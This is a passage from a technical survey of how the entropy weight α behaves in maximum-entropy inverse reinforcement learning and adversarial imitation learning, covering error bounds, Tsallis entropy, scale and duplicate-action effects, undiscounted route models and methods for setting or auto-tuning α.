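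Part of this is only a change of units, which leaves the relative error the same. But when the size of the reward is fixed, a larger α causes a real loss because it makes the demonstrator's choices depend less on the reward.

The Belomestny and colleagues rates describe this second case. They assume that the states have D continuous dimensions and that the action values are smooth functions of the state, with roughly b bounded derivatives. For N recorded steps and A actions, the bound on the squared reward error is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

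(α²Aτ/N)^(2b/(D + 2b))

where τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps it takes for the demonstrator's current state to stop depending on where it started. With D = 2 and b = 2, the exponent is 2/3. Halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data. With D = 20, the exponent falls to 1/6 and the same improvement takes 64 times as much.

For D = 2, doubling α multiplies the bound by about 2.5. The factor of α² alone would multiply it by 4, but a larger α also flattens the policy, which makes the policy easier to estimate and offsets part of the increase. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no estimator can improve on this worst-case dependence on α and N.

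A small α can cause trouble because logarithms magnify errors in small probabilities. The general bound grows with ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability that the fitted policies are allowed to give any action. If the values of two actions differ by at most 1, a soft-optimal policy gives the worse action a probability of at least 11.9% at α = 0.5, but this minimum falls to 0.0045% at α = 0.1.

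These guarantees require a known α, and they apply to the smallest reward that explains the behaviour, which may not be the demonstrator's own reward. The projection also requires the transition probabilities. If we approximate them, the bound on the resulting reward error includes the factor 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99.

The choice of shaping term also affects the errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) instead fixes the average reward under a reference policy. Its error bound multiplies the log-policy error by 1/(1 − γ). The projection avoids this factor when the transition probabilities are known.

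### Other measures of randomness

Shannon entropy produces the logarithm in these formulas and keeps every action's probability above zero. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its effect as a pull towards the uniform policy. The paper also considers relative entropy, which measures randomness against a reference policy and so pulls towards that policy instead. Relative entropy is useful if we already know something about how the demonstrator behaves.

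**Tsallis entropy** changes how the pull treats unlikely actions. For an index q, it is proportional to (1 − Σ p^q)/(q − 1), and it approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, use q = 2, with the entropy ½(1 − Σ p²) at each step. They prove that it is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so the matching policy with the highest entropy is again unique. The policy becomes

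π(a|s) = max(Q(s,a)/α − τ(s), 0)

where τ(s) is now a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Probabilities rise in a straight line with the action value, and actions below the threshold get exactly zero.

An index below 1 has the opposite effect. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses q = ½, for which the probability of a poor action falls only as the inverse square of its disadvantage. To compare the three models, suppose we fit each to the 88.1% demonstrator, then increase the reward gap without changing α.

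| Index | Probability of the worse action at the fitted gap | At twice the gap | At three times the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = ½ | 11.9% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| q = 1 (Shannon) | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| q = 2 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |

The review *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how increasing q continuously changes policies from dense to sparse, approaching a greedy policy as q becomes large. It lists reported benefits that include more stable learning and automatically removing bad actions from large sets.

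With q = 2, finite weights can also explain a demonstrator who never takes some action. In the earlier three-action example, the demonstrator who always took the action worth 2 required an infinite weight under Shannon entropy, but here a weight of α is enough. However, any larger weight fits equally well, because the behaviour gives only an upper limit on how good an action with zero probability can be.

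The zeros also change the forecasting guarantee. Lee and colleagues prove that their policy minimises the worst-case Brier score, which is half the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecast gives zero probability to an action that then occurs, the Brier score is at most 1, while the log loss is infinite.

They also derived the same general objective with Tsallis entropy in place of Shannon entropy, and tested an adversarial version. In a simulation with four goals, they trained on 300 demonstrations that reached different goals. Their method and a Shannon version earned similar returns, but only theirs learned to reach all four goals. On four simulated control tasks with 4 to 25 demonstrations, their method earned the highest returns on three as the number of demonstrations grew, and did about the same as the Shannon version on the fourth.

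These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the choice of entropy. Both methods represented a policy as a mixture of bell curves, but Lee and colleagues' method could also give some curves zero weight. Lee and colleagues had an exact formula for the Tsallis entropy of a mixture but only an approximation for its Shannon entropy. On the control tasks, they chose the best number of curves by exhaustive search and repeated each run only three times.

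Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to any strongly convex penalty Ω on the action probabilities, with Ω equal to −α times the entropy in the cases above. They give a formula for a reward that explains a policy π_D:

r(s,a) = Ω′(a) − Σ_b π_D(b|s) Ω′(b) + Ω(π_D(·|s))

Here Ω′(a) is the slope of Ω with respect to the probability of action a, evaluated at π_D. For Shannon entropy, the formula gives α ln π_D(a|s). For the Tsallis entropy used by Lee and colleagues, it gives α(π_D(a|s) − ½ − ½ Σ_b π_D(b|s)²), which is finite even for an action the demonstrator never takes. This reward is also much less sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If one of two actions has a probability of 2% and we estimate 1%, its reward changes by 0.69α under Shannon entropy but only by about 0.02α under Tsallis entropy.

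Jeon and colleagues tested an adversarial method based on this formula. In a choice among four actions, it recovered the correct rewards when the demonstrator used all four. When the demonstrator used only two, an ordinary neural network got the rewards of the unused actions wrong because the training data eventually contained no examples of them. A network that represented the reward through a probability distribution recovered those rewards.

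The experiments compared q = 1, 1.5 and 2 on simulated walking and running tasks with 100 demonstrations. All three reached expert performance on three of the four tasks, but none did so within two million steps on the fourth, a four-legged robot. In most cases q = 2 matched the expert's action probabilities most closely and q = 1 least closely, even where their scores were similar.

The learned rewards were less successful. When Jeon and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on the rewards from these continuous tasks, the agents did not properly approach the expert's behaviour. They suspect the cause is the high variance of probability densities, which have no upper limit when actions are continuous. But in a navigation task with eight directions, new agents trained on the learned rewards came close to the expert's behaviour, and the rewards were better with α at 5 or 10 than at 1.

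## Why one weight acts differently in different environments

In the navigation task that Jeon and colleagues used, an α of 5 or 10 gave better rewards than an α of 1. We can infer little from this about which α to use elsewhere. Even with a fixed reward, the effect of α depends on the size of the returns, the number of actions, the length of the task and, for continuous actions, the units of the action.

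### Differences in return

Changing the units of the reward changes the behaviour unless α changes by the same factor. Suppose a commuter's reward is minus her travel time, and one of two routes is a minute faster. With α = 1 and times in minutes, she takes the faster route on 73.1% of mornings. With times in seconds, the gap is 60, and she takes it practically every morning with the same α.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) tried temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 when fitting maximum entropy models to people's routes. Most of their models started from costs based on predicted travel times, so the same temperatures would have a very different effect if those times were converted to hours.

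The action probabilities depend on the difference in return, which includes all later rewards. Suppose one of two actions leads to a state where the reward is 0.1 higher on every step from then on. At γ = 0.9 the returns differ by 0.9, and with α = 1 the softmax gives the better action a probability of 71%. At γ = 0.99 the returns differ by 9.9, and the probability rises to 99.995%.

### The number of actions

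The entropy term adds α ln n to the value of a state with n equally good actions. At α = 0.1, the bonus is 0.14 for four actions and 0.46 for a hundred, so the state with a hundred actions gets 0.32 more value, even if the extra actions achieve nothing new.

Listing an action twice also raises its total probability, as with the two pavements of Mill Lane. If two options are equally good, listing the second twice changes the split from 50/50 to 33/67. k copies of an action behave like a single action worth α ln k more. The effect is smaller when α is small and the options are not tied. If the first option is better by 1, listing the second twice lowers the first option's probability from 73.1% to 57.6% at α = 1, but only from 99.995% to 99.991% at α = 0.1.

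Duplicates can distort the learned reward too. Suppose a person passes an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, and the model lists one path on the left and three nearly identical ones on the right. The best fit gives the left path a reward α ln 3, or about 1.10α, higher than each right-hand path, although the person has no preference between the sides.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories like it:

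p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)/α) / Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′)

Here R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ. The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. If three trajectories have identical features and no others are similar to them, each gets a third of its usual weight, so together they count as one option.

An experiment tested the idea on 80 people recruited online, who chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% went left. The ordinary softmax predicted from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group would go left, while the new model predicted 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the new model's.

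The second group had 37 people, too few to rule out that they only partly grouped the paths. The experiment also didn't test the bell curve, because Bobu and colleagues counted the three right-hand paths as one option.

In a later experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Exact inference would require summing over every possible trajectory, so the program used random samples of alternatives. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the weights inferred from a single demonstration varied less between samples under the new model than under the ordinary softmax, provided the samples contained no more than 100 trajectories. When the program pooled all 12 demonstrations, the weights varied less under the ordinary softmax. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so the experiment could compare the models' consistency but not their accuracy.

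### Long tasks and rewards for finishing

The entropy bonus accumulates over time, up to α ln n/(1 − γ) when every state has n actions. For α = 0.1, four actions and γ = 0.99, this maximum is 13.9.

Suppose a robot in a doorway can either finish its task for a reward of 10 or enter a room it can never leave. In the room, it can always move in four directions, and nothing gives a reward. The room's value is discounted by one step.

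| α | Value of entering the room | Probability of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.86 | practically 100% |
| 0.07 | 9.61 | 99.6% |
| 0.075 | 10.29 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 13.72 | practically 0% |

Increasing α from 0.07 to 0.075 reverses the robot's behaviour. The discount factor matters just as much. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the room is worth only 1.25, and the robot almost always finishes. With a time limit instead of discounting, the bonus exceeds 10 once the limit is more than 72 steps.

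The same effect changes the reward we infer from a demonstrator. If a demonstrator finishes 95% of the time and we fix the reward in the room at zero, then with α = 0.1 we infer a reward for finishing of 14.0 at γ = 0.99 but 1.5 at γ = 0.9.

All of this assumes that the bonus stops when the task ends. Gleave and Toyer suggest treating a finished run as staying forever in an absorbing state that has its own learned reward. In the example with α = 0.1, a reward of 0.139 per step in that state would cancel the room's advantage.

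Many implementations implicitly set the absorbing state's reward to zero. If the reward network can only output positive numbers, longer runs then always score better, whatever the network has learned. The entropy bonus also favors longer runs, because it acts like a small positive reward on every step. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing existing algorithms on fixed-length tasks, which avoid the problem.

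### Tasks without discounting

Route models usually don't discount, since a minute at the end of a trip matters as much as one at the start. Their values can then be infinite. Suppose a driver who has reached her street can park at no cost, or drive round the block to the left or right at a cost of c and face the same choice again. There are 2^k ways of making k loops before parking, each with weight exp(−kc/α). With x = 2 exp(−c/α), the total weight is

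1 + x + x² + x³ + …

This sum is finite only if x is below 1, which means that c must exceed α ln 2. The driver then parks with probability 1 − x each time she has the choice. With c = 1:

| α | Probability of parking at each choice | Average number of loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 26.4% | 2.8 |
| 1.4 | 2.1% | 47 |
| 1.443 or more | none | no finite average |

Barnes and colleagues prove the corresponding condition for a whole road network. They use a table with an entry of exp(−cost/α) for each permitted move between road segments, leaving out the destination. Multiplying by this table extends every path by one segment, and the table's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the total weight eventually grows with each multiplication. The log loss is finite if that factor is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. An easier check is to add up the entries for the exits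 from each segment, because the factor must be below 1 if every sum is. If every segment has three exits, it is enough for each move to cost more than α ln 3, or about 1.10α.

Fitting can break this condition because it changes the costs. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the loss, mostly when costs came close to zero. They controlled the spikes by carefully choosing the starting costs, learning rates and stopping rules. They also prove that when costs are linear in the weights, the weights with a finite loss form a convex set, so the loss is also finite at any point between two of them.

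Transport researchers use the same undiscounted model under the name recursive logit. Substituting z(s) = exp(V(s)/α) makes the soft Bellman equations linear, so a computer can solve them directly. But the solution is meaningless if the costs are too low. In the parking example, z = 1/(1 − x) is negative when x exceeds 1, but z is an exponential and can't be negative. Fitting the model therefore also requires keeping the costs high enough.

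Another approach to route choice is to give the model a short list of candidate routes, which keeps the sum finite at any α. Barnes and colleagues decided against this for Google Maps because the route the traveller took was often not among the five or so candidates that its routing service returns.

Receding horizon inverse planning applies the softmax for only H steps and assumes the agent takes the highest-reward route after that. Entropy can then accumulate over at most H steps, so the values stay finite at any α. Setting H to 1 gives the Boltzmann-rational policy, and an unlimited H gives the maximum entropy policy. In the parking example with H = 1, the driver parks with probability 1/(1 + x), which is at least one third however large α is.

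In tests on nine cities, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than ordinary maximum entropy. The gain in accuracy was small. The best version of the new method matched 50.3% of driving trips exactly, and the best version of maximum entropy matched 50.1%. Learning the costs made a much larger difference. On the worldwide network of about 200 million road segments, the new method matched 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for travel times with hand-tuned penalties.

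### Continuous actions

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, entropy is −∫ p(a) ln p(a) da, where p is a probability density. Its value depends on the unit of a. An angle spread evenly over a range of 1 radian has an entropy of zero. The same range is 57.3 degrees wide, so in degrees the entropy is ln 57.3, or 4.05. With α = 0.1, switching to degrees adds 0.405 to the bonus on every step.

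If every run has the same length or never ends, this adds the same total for every policy, so the best policy stays the same even though the reported entropy changes. A program that tunes α towards a target entropy must convert the target too.

Changing the unit of the actions can change the policy if actions affect when the run ends. Suppose the robot in the doorway can steer anywhere within a range of 1 radian inside the room, instead of choosing among four directions. If the angle is measured in radians, the room has a value of 0, so the robot finishes to collect the reward of 10. If it is measured in degrees, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the room has a value of about 40, and the robot practically never finishes.

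Measuring actions in a unit that varies from state to state can change the policy even when runs never end. Suppose a car can safely steer over a range four times as wide at low speed as at high speed. If we measure steering in radians, the entropy bonus is up to α ln 4 larger per step at low speed. If we measure steering as a fraction of the safe range, this advantage disappears.

A nonlinear change of scale also affects the policy. If all speeds from 1 to 10 metres per second are equally good, maximising the entropy of speed gives an 11% chance of going slower than 2 metres per second, while maximising the entropy of its logarithm gives a 30% chance.

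One solution is relative entropy, with its pull towards a reference policy π_ref. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, subtract α times the KL divergence of the policy from π_ref at each step, and prove that exactly one policy is optimal for every positive α. For a finite list of actions, the value becomes

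V(s) = α ln Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The KL divergence compares two densities for the same action, so a change of units cancels out. It also removes the bonus for having many actions. With a uniform reference policy, wandering at random in the four-direction room gets no bonus, and the robot finishes at every α in the table. Listing an action twice also makes no difference, as long as the two copies split the original action's reference probability.

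The modeller now has to choose the reference policy, and a policy that is uniform in speed is not uniform in the logarithm of speed. The choice of reference policy can also make some rewards unobtainable. In an example from Jhaveri and colleagues, the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 and only ½ earns a reward. A uniform reference policy has zero probability of picking ½, and so does the optimal policy at every positive α.

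### Tasks that never end

The 2010 method uses products of action probabilities, which are awkward when histories are infinite. Without discounting, the total entropy can also be infinite. Bloem and Bambos (2014) therefore discounted both the entropy and the features in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, and showed that the solution is a soft-optimal policy. They compared three algorithms on a simple queueing model inspired by air traffic management. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) also optimises over policies instead of histories when the horizon is infinite, and considers only policies that don't change over time.

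*Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Bloem and Bambos, 2018) added a version that maximises the long-run average entropy per step, and proved that both this version and the discounted one can be rewritten as convex problems. In the average version, the entropy bonus doesn't depend on a discount factor. For four actions and α = 0.1, it is at most 0.139 per step, which we can compare directly with the average reward per step. But a single reward of 10 averages to zero over an endless run, so this version suits continuing tasks, such as managing a queue, better than tasks that end.

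*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (2023) develops an algorithm for the average-reward case with a single decision-maker. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), Alkır, Saldı and colleagues extend it to mean-field games, in which each member of a very large population responds to how the population is distributed across states. They require the learned policy to keep that distribution at its observed value and to match the demonstrators' average features.

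With average rewards there is no γ to shrink the error on each pass of soft value iteration, so Alkır and colleagues obtain the shrinkage from the transition probabilities:

1. Assume that each next state y has a probability of at least ξ(y), whatever the current state and action, and that these minimums add up to more than 0 but less than 1.
2. Subtract ξ(y) from every transition probability. What remains adds up to κ = 1 − Σ ξ(y).
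3. The part we subtracted would have added the same amount to every action value, so leaving it out does not change the policy.
4. Each pass now multiplies the largest error by κ or less.

In one example, consumers stay with a service provider or switch to another. There are four states, and the probability of moving to each is at least 0.05 at every step, so κ is 0.8 and 21 passes reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size. A road network does not satisfy the assumption, because no road segment is one step away from all the others.

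After 80,000 updates, the learned probabilities in this example were within 0.07 of the demonstrators'. In a second example, which has linear rewards, owners of infected computers decide when to repair them. The largest error there was 0.14, at the severity level where the demonstrators start to repair. Both sets of demonstrators always take the same action in a given state, which a softmax with finite weights can only approximate. Alkır and colleagues gave the algorithm exact long-run averages, so the examples do not show how well it works with a limited record.

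## Setting the weight in deep imitation learning

In deep imitation learning, a neural network supplies the reward and usually keeps changing while the policy trains. The effect of α depends on the size of the returns, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers either fix α, often after a search over several values, or set a target entropy and have the program adjust α to reach it.

### Fixed values

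The early deep methods now serve mostly as baselines, but their settings show how widely the chosen values ranged.

| Method | Tasks | α |
|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial imitation learning (2016) | Simulated reaching | 0, 0.001 and 0.01 compared |
| | Eight other control tasks | 0 |
| AIRL (2017) | Three simulated robots | 0.1 |
| | Moving a point through a maze | 1 |
| IQ-Learn (2021) | Simulated robots | 0.01 |
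| | Atari video games | 0.0001, with 0.001 also working |
| | Small tasks, learned from recorded data alone | 0.01 or 0.001 |

Fu and colleagues chose their values for AIRL by grid search, which tries combinations from a fixed list. Garg and colleagues had to tune the entropy weight for IQ-Learn, but they could keep the other default settings of the reinforcement learning algorithms it builds on.

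The largest value in the table is 10,000 times the smallest one above zero, but that doesn't mean the policies differed as much in randomness. In IQ-Learn, for example, the effect of α depends on the penalty on the reward. Suppose the penalty is c times the squared reward, averaged over the demonstrator's data. The distance between the two behaviours is then χ²/4c, where χ² is the sum of (ρ_π − ρ_D)²/ρ_D over states and actions. The policy minimises

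χ²/4c − αH(π)

Multiplying by 4c gives χ² − 4cαH(π), so the policy depends only on the product cα, and a paper that reports α without c does not fully specify the setting. For the demonstrator who picks the better of two actions 88.1% of the time, c = 0.1 with α = 1 gives a policy that picks it 84.5% of the time, and so does c = 0.5 with α = 0.2.

Adversarial methods have a similar problem, because researchers convert the classifier's output into a reward in different ways. Suppose the classifier's probability D that an action came from the demonstrator is 10% for one action and 1% for another. Under the reward −ln(1 − D), which generative adversarial imitation learning uses, the two actions differ by 0.095. Under AIRL's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), they differ by 2.4. If the actions are otherwise equal, a softmax with α = 0.1 picks the first action 72% of the time under the first reward and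 practically always under the second.

The best α can also change with the amount of data, as the reaching task shows. Ho and Ermon trained seven policies for each setting and reported these average returns. The expert scored −4.1 and random actions scored −43.2.

| Demonstrations | α = 0 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −67.2 | −32.4 | −46.7 |
| 11 | −6.1 | −6.6 | −9.3 |
| 18 | −8.3 | −5.7 | −5.0 |

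The best α differs in each row. With four demonstrations, the policies trained without entropy did worse on average than random actions. Raising α from 0 to 0.001 improved on this, and that is the only difference Ho and Ermon found statistically significant. The others may be noise, since the returns varied a great deal and, without entropy, the average was worse with 18 demonstrations than with 11. Copying the demonstrator's actions directly scored −11.0 with four demonstrations and −4.8 with 18, better than the adversarial method at any α. The adversarial method was therefore a poor choice for this task, and the entropy term only partly made up for that.

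In the more recent *RIZE*, Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) extend IQ-Learn by learning the whole distribution of returns and pulling the reward towards two targets that move during training, one for the demonstrator's data and one for the policy's. They used α = 0.05 with three demonstrations and 0.1 with ten, on four running and walking tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They report that smaller values of α make training more stable, and they attribute this to the policy needing to explore less when it has demonstrations to follow.

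Karimi and Ebadzadeh's published sweep compares two entropy weights, 0.05 and 0.5, on Ant, a four-legged robot, with three demonstrations and five runs each. The higher weight did worse, and they warn that high weights can make the policy collapse. Because the sweep tests just two weights a factor of ten apart, it can't show the weight at which performance starts to drop.

A bound they prove suggests a possible cause. The gap between Q(s,a) and γQ(s′,a′) is at most the size of the target reward plus the training error plus an entropy term, γα|ln π(a′|s′)|. If the logarithm is about 10 in size, the entropy term is about 0.5 at α = 0.05 and about 5 at α = 0.5. The policy's target reward starts at 5, so at α = 0.5 the entropy term can be as large as the target reward.

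The trade-off between bias and variance would suggest using a larger α with fewer demonstrations, since a larger α limits how closely a policy can fit a short record. RIZE does the opposite, but it isn't good evidence against that argument because Karimi and Ebadzadeh don't report a comparison of 0.05 and 0.1 on the same number of demonstrations. They also used a reward penalty of 0.5 on the humanoid robot and 0.1 on the other three tasks. If the penalty acts roughly as it does in IQ-Learn, the same α had a stronger effect on the humanoid.

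### Searching without the true reward

Searching for a good setting requires a way to score each candidate. Benchmark tasks come with a reward, so researchers can pick the setting whose policy gets the highest reward. Real imitation problems have no such reward, so researchers need a substitute.

One substitute is held-out likelihood, the probability that the policy gives to demonstrations it didn't train on. This can favour too much randomness. Suppose a demonstrator always steers at exactly the right angle, and the trained network is typically off by 0.1 radians. If the policy adds Gaussian noise to the network's output, the likelihood is highest when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, because the noise has to account for the network's errors. The search would then choose a noisy policy, and the noise would make the steering worse.

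Held-out likelihood also covers only recorded states. A policy that acts correctly 99% of the time in those states has a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without a mistake, and held-out likelihood doesn't measure whether the policy recovers after making one.

Comparing occupancy measures takes into account the states the policy reaches, but the distance between them is hard to estimate from a few trajectories. With many state variables, a flexible classifier can learn to separate almost any two small samples, so the estimated distance may be close to its maximum at every α. Measuring the distance to the training demonstrations also biases the choice towards a lower α. Training minimises that distance minus α times entropy, so a lower α will tend to give a smaller distance even if the policy overfits.

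A search over α could also compare policies by their return under a proxy reward. The learned reward is a poor proxy because each α produces a reward on its own scale, so a policy can score well just because its reward takes larger values. It is safer to score every policy with the same reward, or to tune α on a similar task whose reward is known. Tuning on a similar task assumes that the same α is best for both tasks, but even within the reaching experiment, the best α differed between 11 and 18 demonstrations.

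Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, ran by far the largest search described here. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and varied over 50 design choices, usually drawing each agent's settings at random. The tasks included making robots run and making a robotic hand open a door or hammer a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations from a single source. People supplied them for one door task and one hammer task, and trained programs supplied them for the other eight. The score was the average return during training under the environment's own reward, so the study shows which settings work but not how to find them without that reward.

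The study tested four reinforcement learning algorithms. Soft actor-critic keeps the policy's entropy above a set minimum, and PPO adds an entropy bonus with a fixed weight. TD3 and D4PG train deterministic policies, so they have no entropy weight to set. Soft actor-critic, TD3 and D4PG performed about equally well overall, and all three needed far fewer environment steps than PPO. Good imitation on these tasks therefore did not require an entropy term in the policy's objective.

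Orsini and colleagues also found that policies usually scored better when they acted without randomness at test time. Entropy can therefore help during training but harm performance afterwards, so the value of α that a search selects will depend on whether it scores the policy with or without randomness.

Among the other choices, the discount factor was one of the most important, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on every task. Rescaling the observations often made more difference than the choice of algorithm or reward formula, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the task. Some choices also interacted strongly. For example, the best learning rate for the classifier depended on the method used to prevent overfitting. Orsini and colleagues warn that varying one choice while holding the others fixed can therefore mislead, and RIZE's sweep of α on the Ant task is a test of that kind.

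Three of their results bear on the choice of a proxy:

- The reward ln D − ln(1 − D) worked best with demonstrations from programs, but −ln(1 − D) worked best with demonstrations from people. Settings tuned on artificial demonstrations may therefore be wrong for human ones.
- In the door task, the environment's reward is highest when the door is fully open, but the people sometimes stopped slightly earlier. A perfect imitation would lose points. The people could also end the task when they chose, while the program always had to continue for 200 steps, so matching their occupancy measure exactly may have been impossible.
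- On five tasks, longer runs went with better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these tasks, largely because it is always positive and so favours longer runs. An entropy bonus does too, and a search could mistake its effect for better imitation.

### Holding entropy at a target

Soft actor-critic avoids choosing α directly. The user sets a target h₀ for the average entropy of a single action, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose average entropy h is at least h₀. The update for α follows in three steps:

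1. Attach a multiplier α ≥ 0 to the constraint, which adds α(h − h₀) to the objective. For a fixed α, the term αh₀ is a constant, so the policy maximises reward plus α times entropy, as before.
2. Minimise over the multiplier. The part of the objective that depends on α is α(h − h₀), and its slope in α is h − h₀.
3. Move α against the slope: α ← α − η(h − h₀), where η is a small step size.

If the policy is less random than the target, α rises, and if it is more random, α falls.

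*Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual default for h₀ is minus the number of action dimensions. For a robot with eight joints, the default is −8 regardless of the demonstrator. The target can be negative because a continuous action has negative entropy when its distribution is narrow. If each action dimension ranges from −1 to 1, an entropy of −1 per dimension corresponds to a uniform distribution of width 0.37, or to a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

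The target is appealing in inverse reinforcement learning because α adjusts to the scale of the reward. Suppose the reward gap between two actions grows from 0.1 to 2 during training. With α fixed at 0.5, the policy's probability of picking the better action rises from 55% to 98.2%. With a target of 0.365, the entropy of a demonstrator who picks the better action 88.1% of the time, α rises from 0.05 to 1 and the probability stays at 88.1%. In practice α takes time to adjust, so a sudden change in the reward still disturbs the policy temporarily.

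The trouble comes when the target differs from the demonstrator's own entropy. Suppose the reward has no bound or penalty and both updates run to their end point:

| Entropy floor | Probability of the better action | Reward gap and α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 88.1% | Both zero |
| 0.365 | 88.1% | Gap is twice α, at any scale |
| 0.50 | 80.0% | Both grow without limit |

With an entropy floor of 0.50, no allowed policy can pick the better action more than 80% of the time. The demonstrator still picks it more often than the policy does, so the reward update keeps widening the reward gap between the actions. A wider gap would push the policy's entropy below the floor, so α rises in proportion to the gap and the policy doesn't change. If the gap can't exceed 1, the process stops with α at 0.72 and the policy still picking the better action 80% of the time.

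A floor of 0.20 allows an exact match, but the only reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal is one that treats both actions alike. The demonstrator's policy lies strictly inside the set of allowed policies, and any preference between the actions would move the best allowed policy to the edge of that set. A real program may never settle at this point, because when the reward gap and α are both close to zero, small changes in either can swing the policy from one action to the other. If the program stops early, it will report whatever reward it has at that moment.

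The default entropy target is often too high for demonstrators whose actions vary little. If a demonstrator's actions have a standard deviation of 0.01, their entropy is about −3.2 per dimension. A policy held at the default of −1 per dimension has a standard deviation about nine times as large. Removing the noise at test time may improve performance, but the program has still learned its reward by comparing the demonstrator with a much noisier policy.

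Choosing the floor well therefore requires an estimate of how random the demonstrator is, which is close to the original problem of choosing α.

### A budget for the whole trajectory

How randomly a demonstrator acts usually varies from state to state. A driver may have many acceptable positions on an empty road but only one in a narrow gateway. Orsini and colleagues describe people who pause before acting. The recorded state stays the same during the pause, so the most likely action in that state is to do nothing, and the useful action has a low probability.

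Zhan and colleagues criticise soft actor-critic for requiring the same randomness in every situation. Strictly speaking, a single α shared by all states controls only the average entropy, so the entropy can still differ between states. But that average is taken over single steps sampled from past experience, and it does not account for how much randomness lies ahead on the trajectory.

The proposal sets a budget for the discounted sum of entropy over the whole trajectory. The program learns one value function for future reward and another for future entropy. The weight α rises when the current entropy plus the predicted future entropy is below the budget, and falls when it is above. The budget is ρh₀/(1 − γ), where ρ is a factor the user chooses. Dividing by 1 − γ turns the one-step target ρh₀ into a discounted total.

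The two value functions are also kept separate so that α does not affect either training target. In soft actor-critic, the value function includes α times future entropy, so its target moves whenever α changes. In inverse reinforcement learning, separating the functions would solve only part of the problem, because the learned reward also keeps changing.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the true reward given. It matched or beat seven other algorithms on all eight simulated control tasks, averaged over five runs. The scores on the humanoid robot show how much each part contributed:

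| Version | Return on the humanoid |
|---|---|
| Existing algorithm, ρ = 1 | 10,829 |
| Existing algorithm, ρ = 20 | 11,455 |
| Separate value functions added | 11,786 |
| Trajectory budget added as well | 12,542 |

The trajectory budget made the largest single difference, but lowering the entropy target made nearly as large a difference before either new component was added. Taken literally, ρ = 20 sets a target of −20 for the average entropy per action dimension. A normal distribution with that entropy has a standard deviation of less than a billionth, so the budget effectively calls for a nearly deterministic policy. Raising ρ to 30 lowered the return to 11,747. The trajectory budget therefore also needs tuning, and Zhan and colleagues used ρ = 20 on two tasks and ρ = 1 on the other six.

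They also argue theoretically that a suitable budget can improve performance, by showing that a smaller budget raises an upper limit on the return. A higher limit allows a higher return but doesn't guarantee one, so the experiments are the better evidence.

An entropy budget for whole trajectories would still need the right total when used to imitate a demonstrator. If the demonstrator's trajectories have less entropy than the budget requires, no policy can both meet the budget and match them exactly.

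Using an entropy target also requires measuring the policy's entropy, which is easy for a bell curve but hard for a diffusion policy, since many sequences of noise can produce the same action. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower bound on the entropy, which lets the program tune α automatically. Thilges and colleagues contrast this with a related method that needs a separate temperature for each task. If the lower bound meets the target, the true entropy does too, but the true entropy may be well above the target. In imitation learning, this could worsen the problem of an entropy floor that is too high, though Thilges and colleagues studied only ordinary reinforcement learning.

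### One α for the classifier and the policy

In adversarial methods, α can enter both the classifier's formula and the policy's objective. AIRL's classifier is exp f/(exp f + π), and training ideally ends with f equal to ln π_D, the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. This is a correct reward for a policy trained with α = 1. If a program uses f as the reward but trains the policy with α = 0.1, the policy for a single choice becomes proportional to π_D^10. A demonstrator who picks the better action 88.1% of the time then produces an imitator that practically always picks it.

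The remedy is to put the same α in the classifier:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)/α) / (exp(f(s,a)/α) + π(a|s))

Now f ends up equal to α ln π_D. By Cao and colleagues' formula, π_D is the soft-optimal policy for this reward at that α, so the classifier and the policy are consistent at any α.

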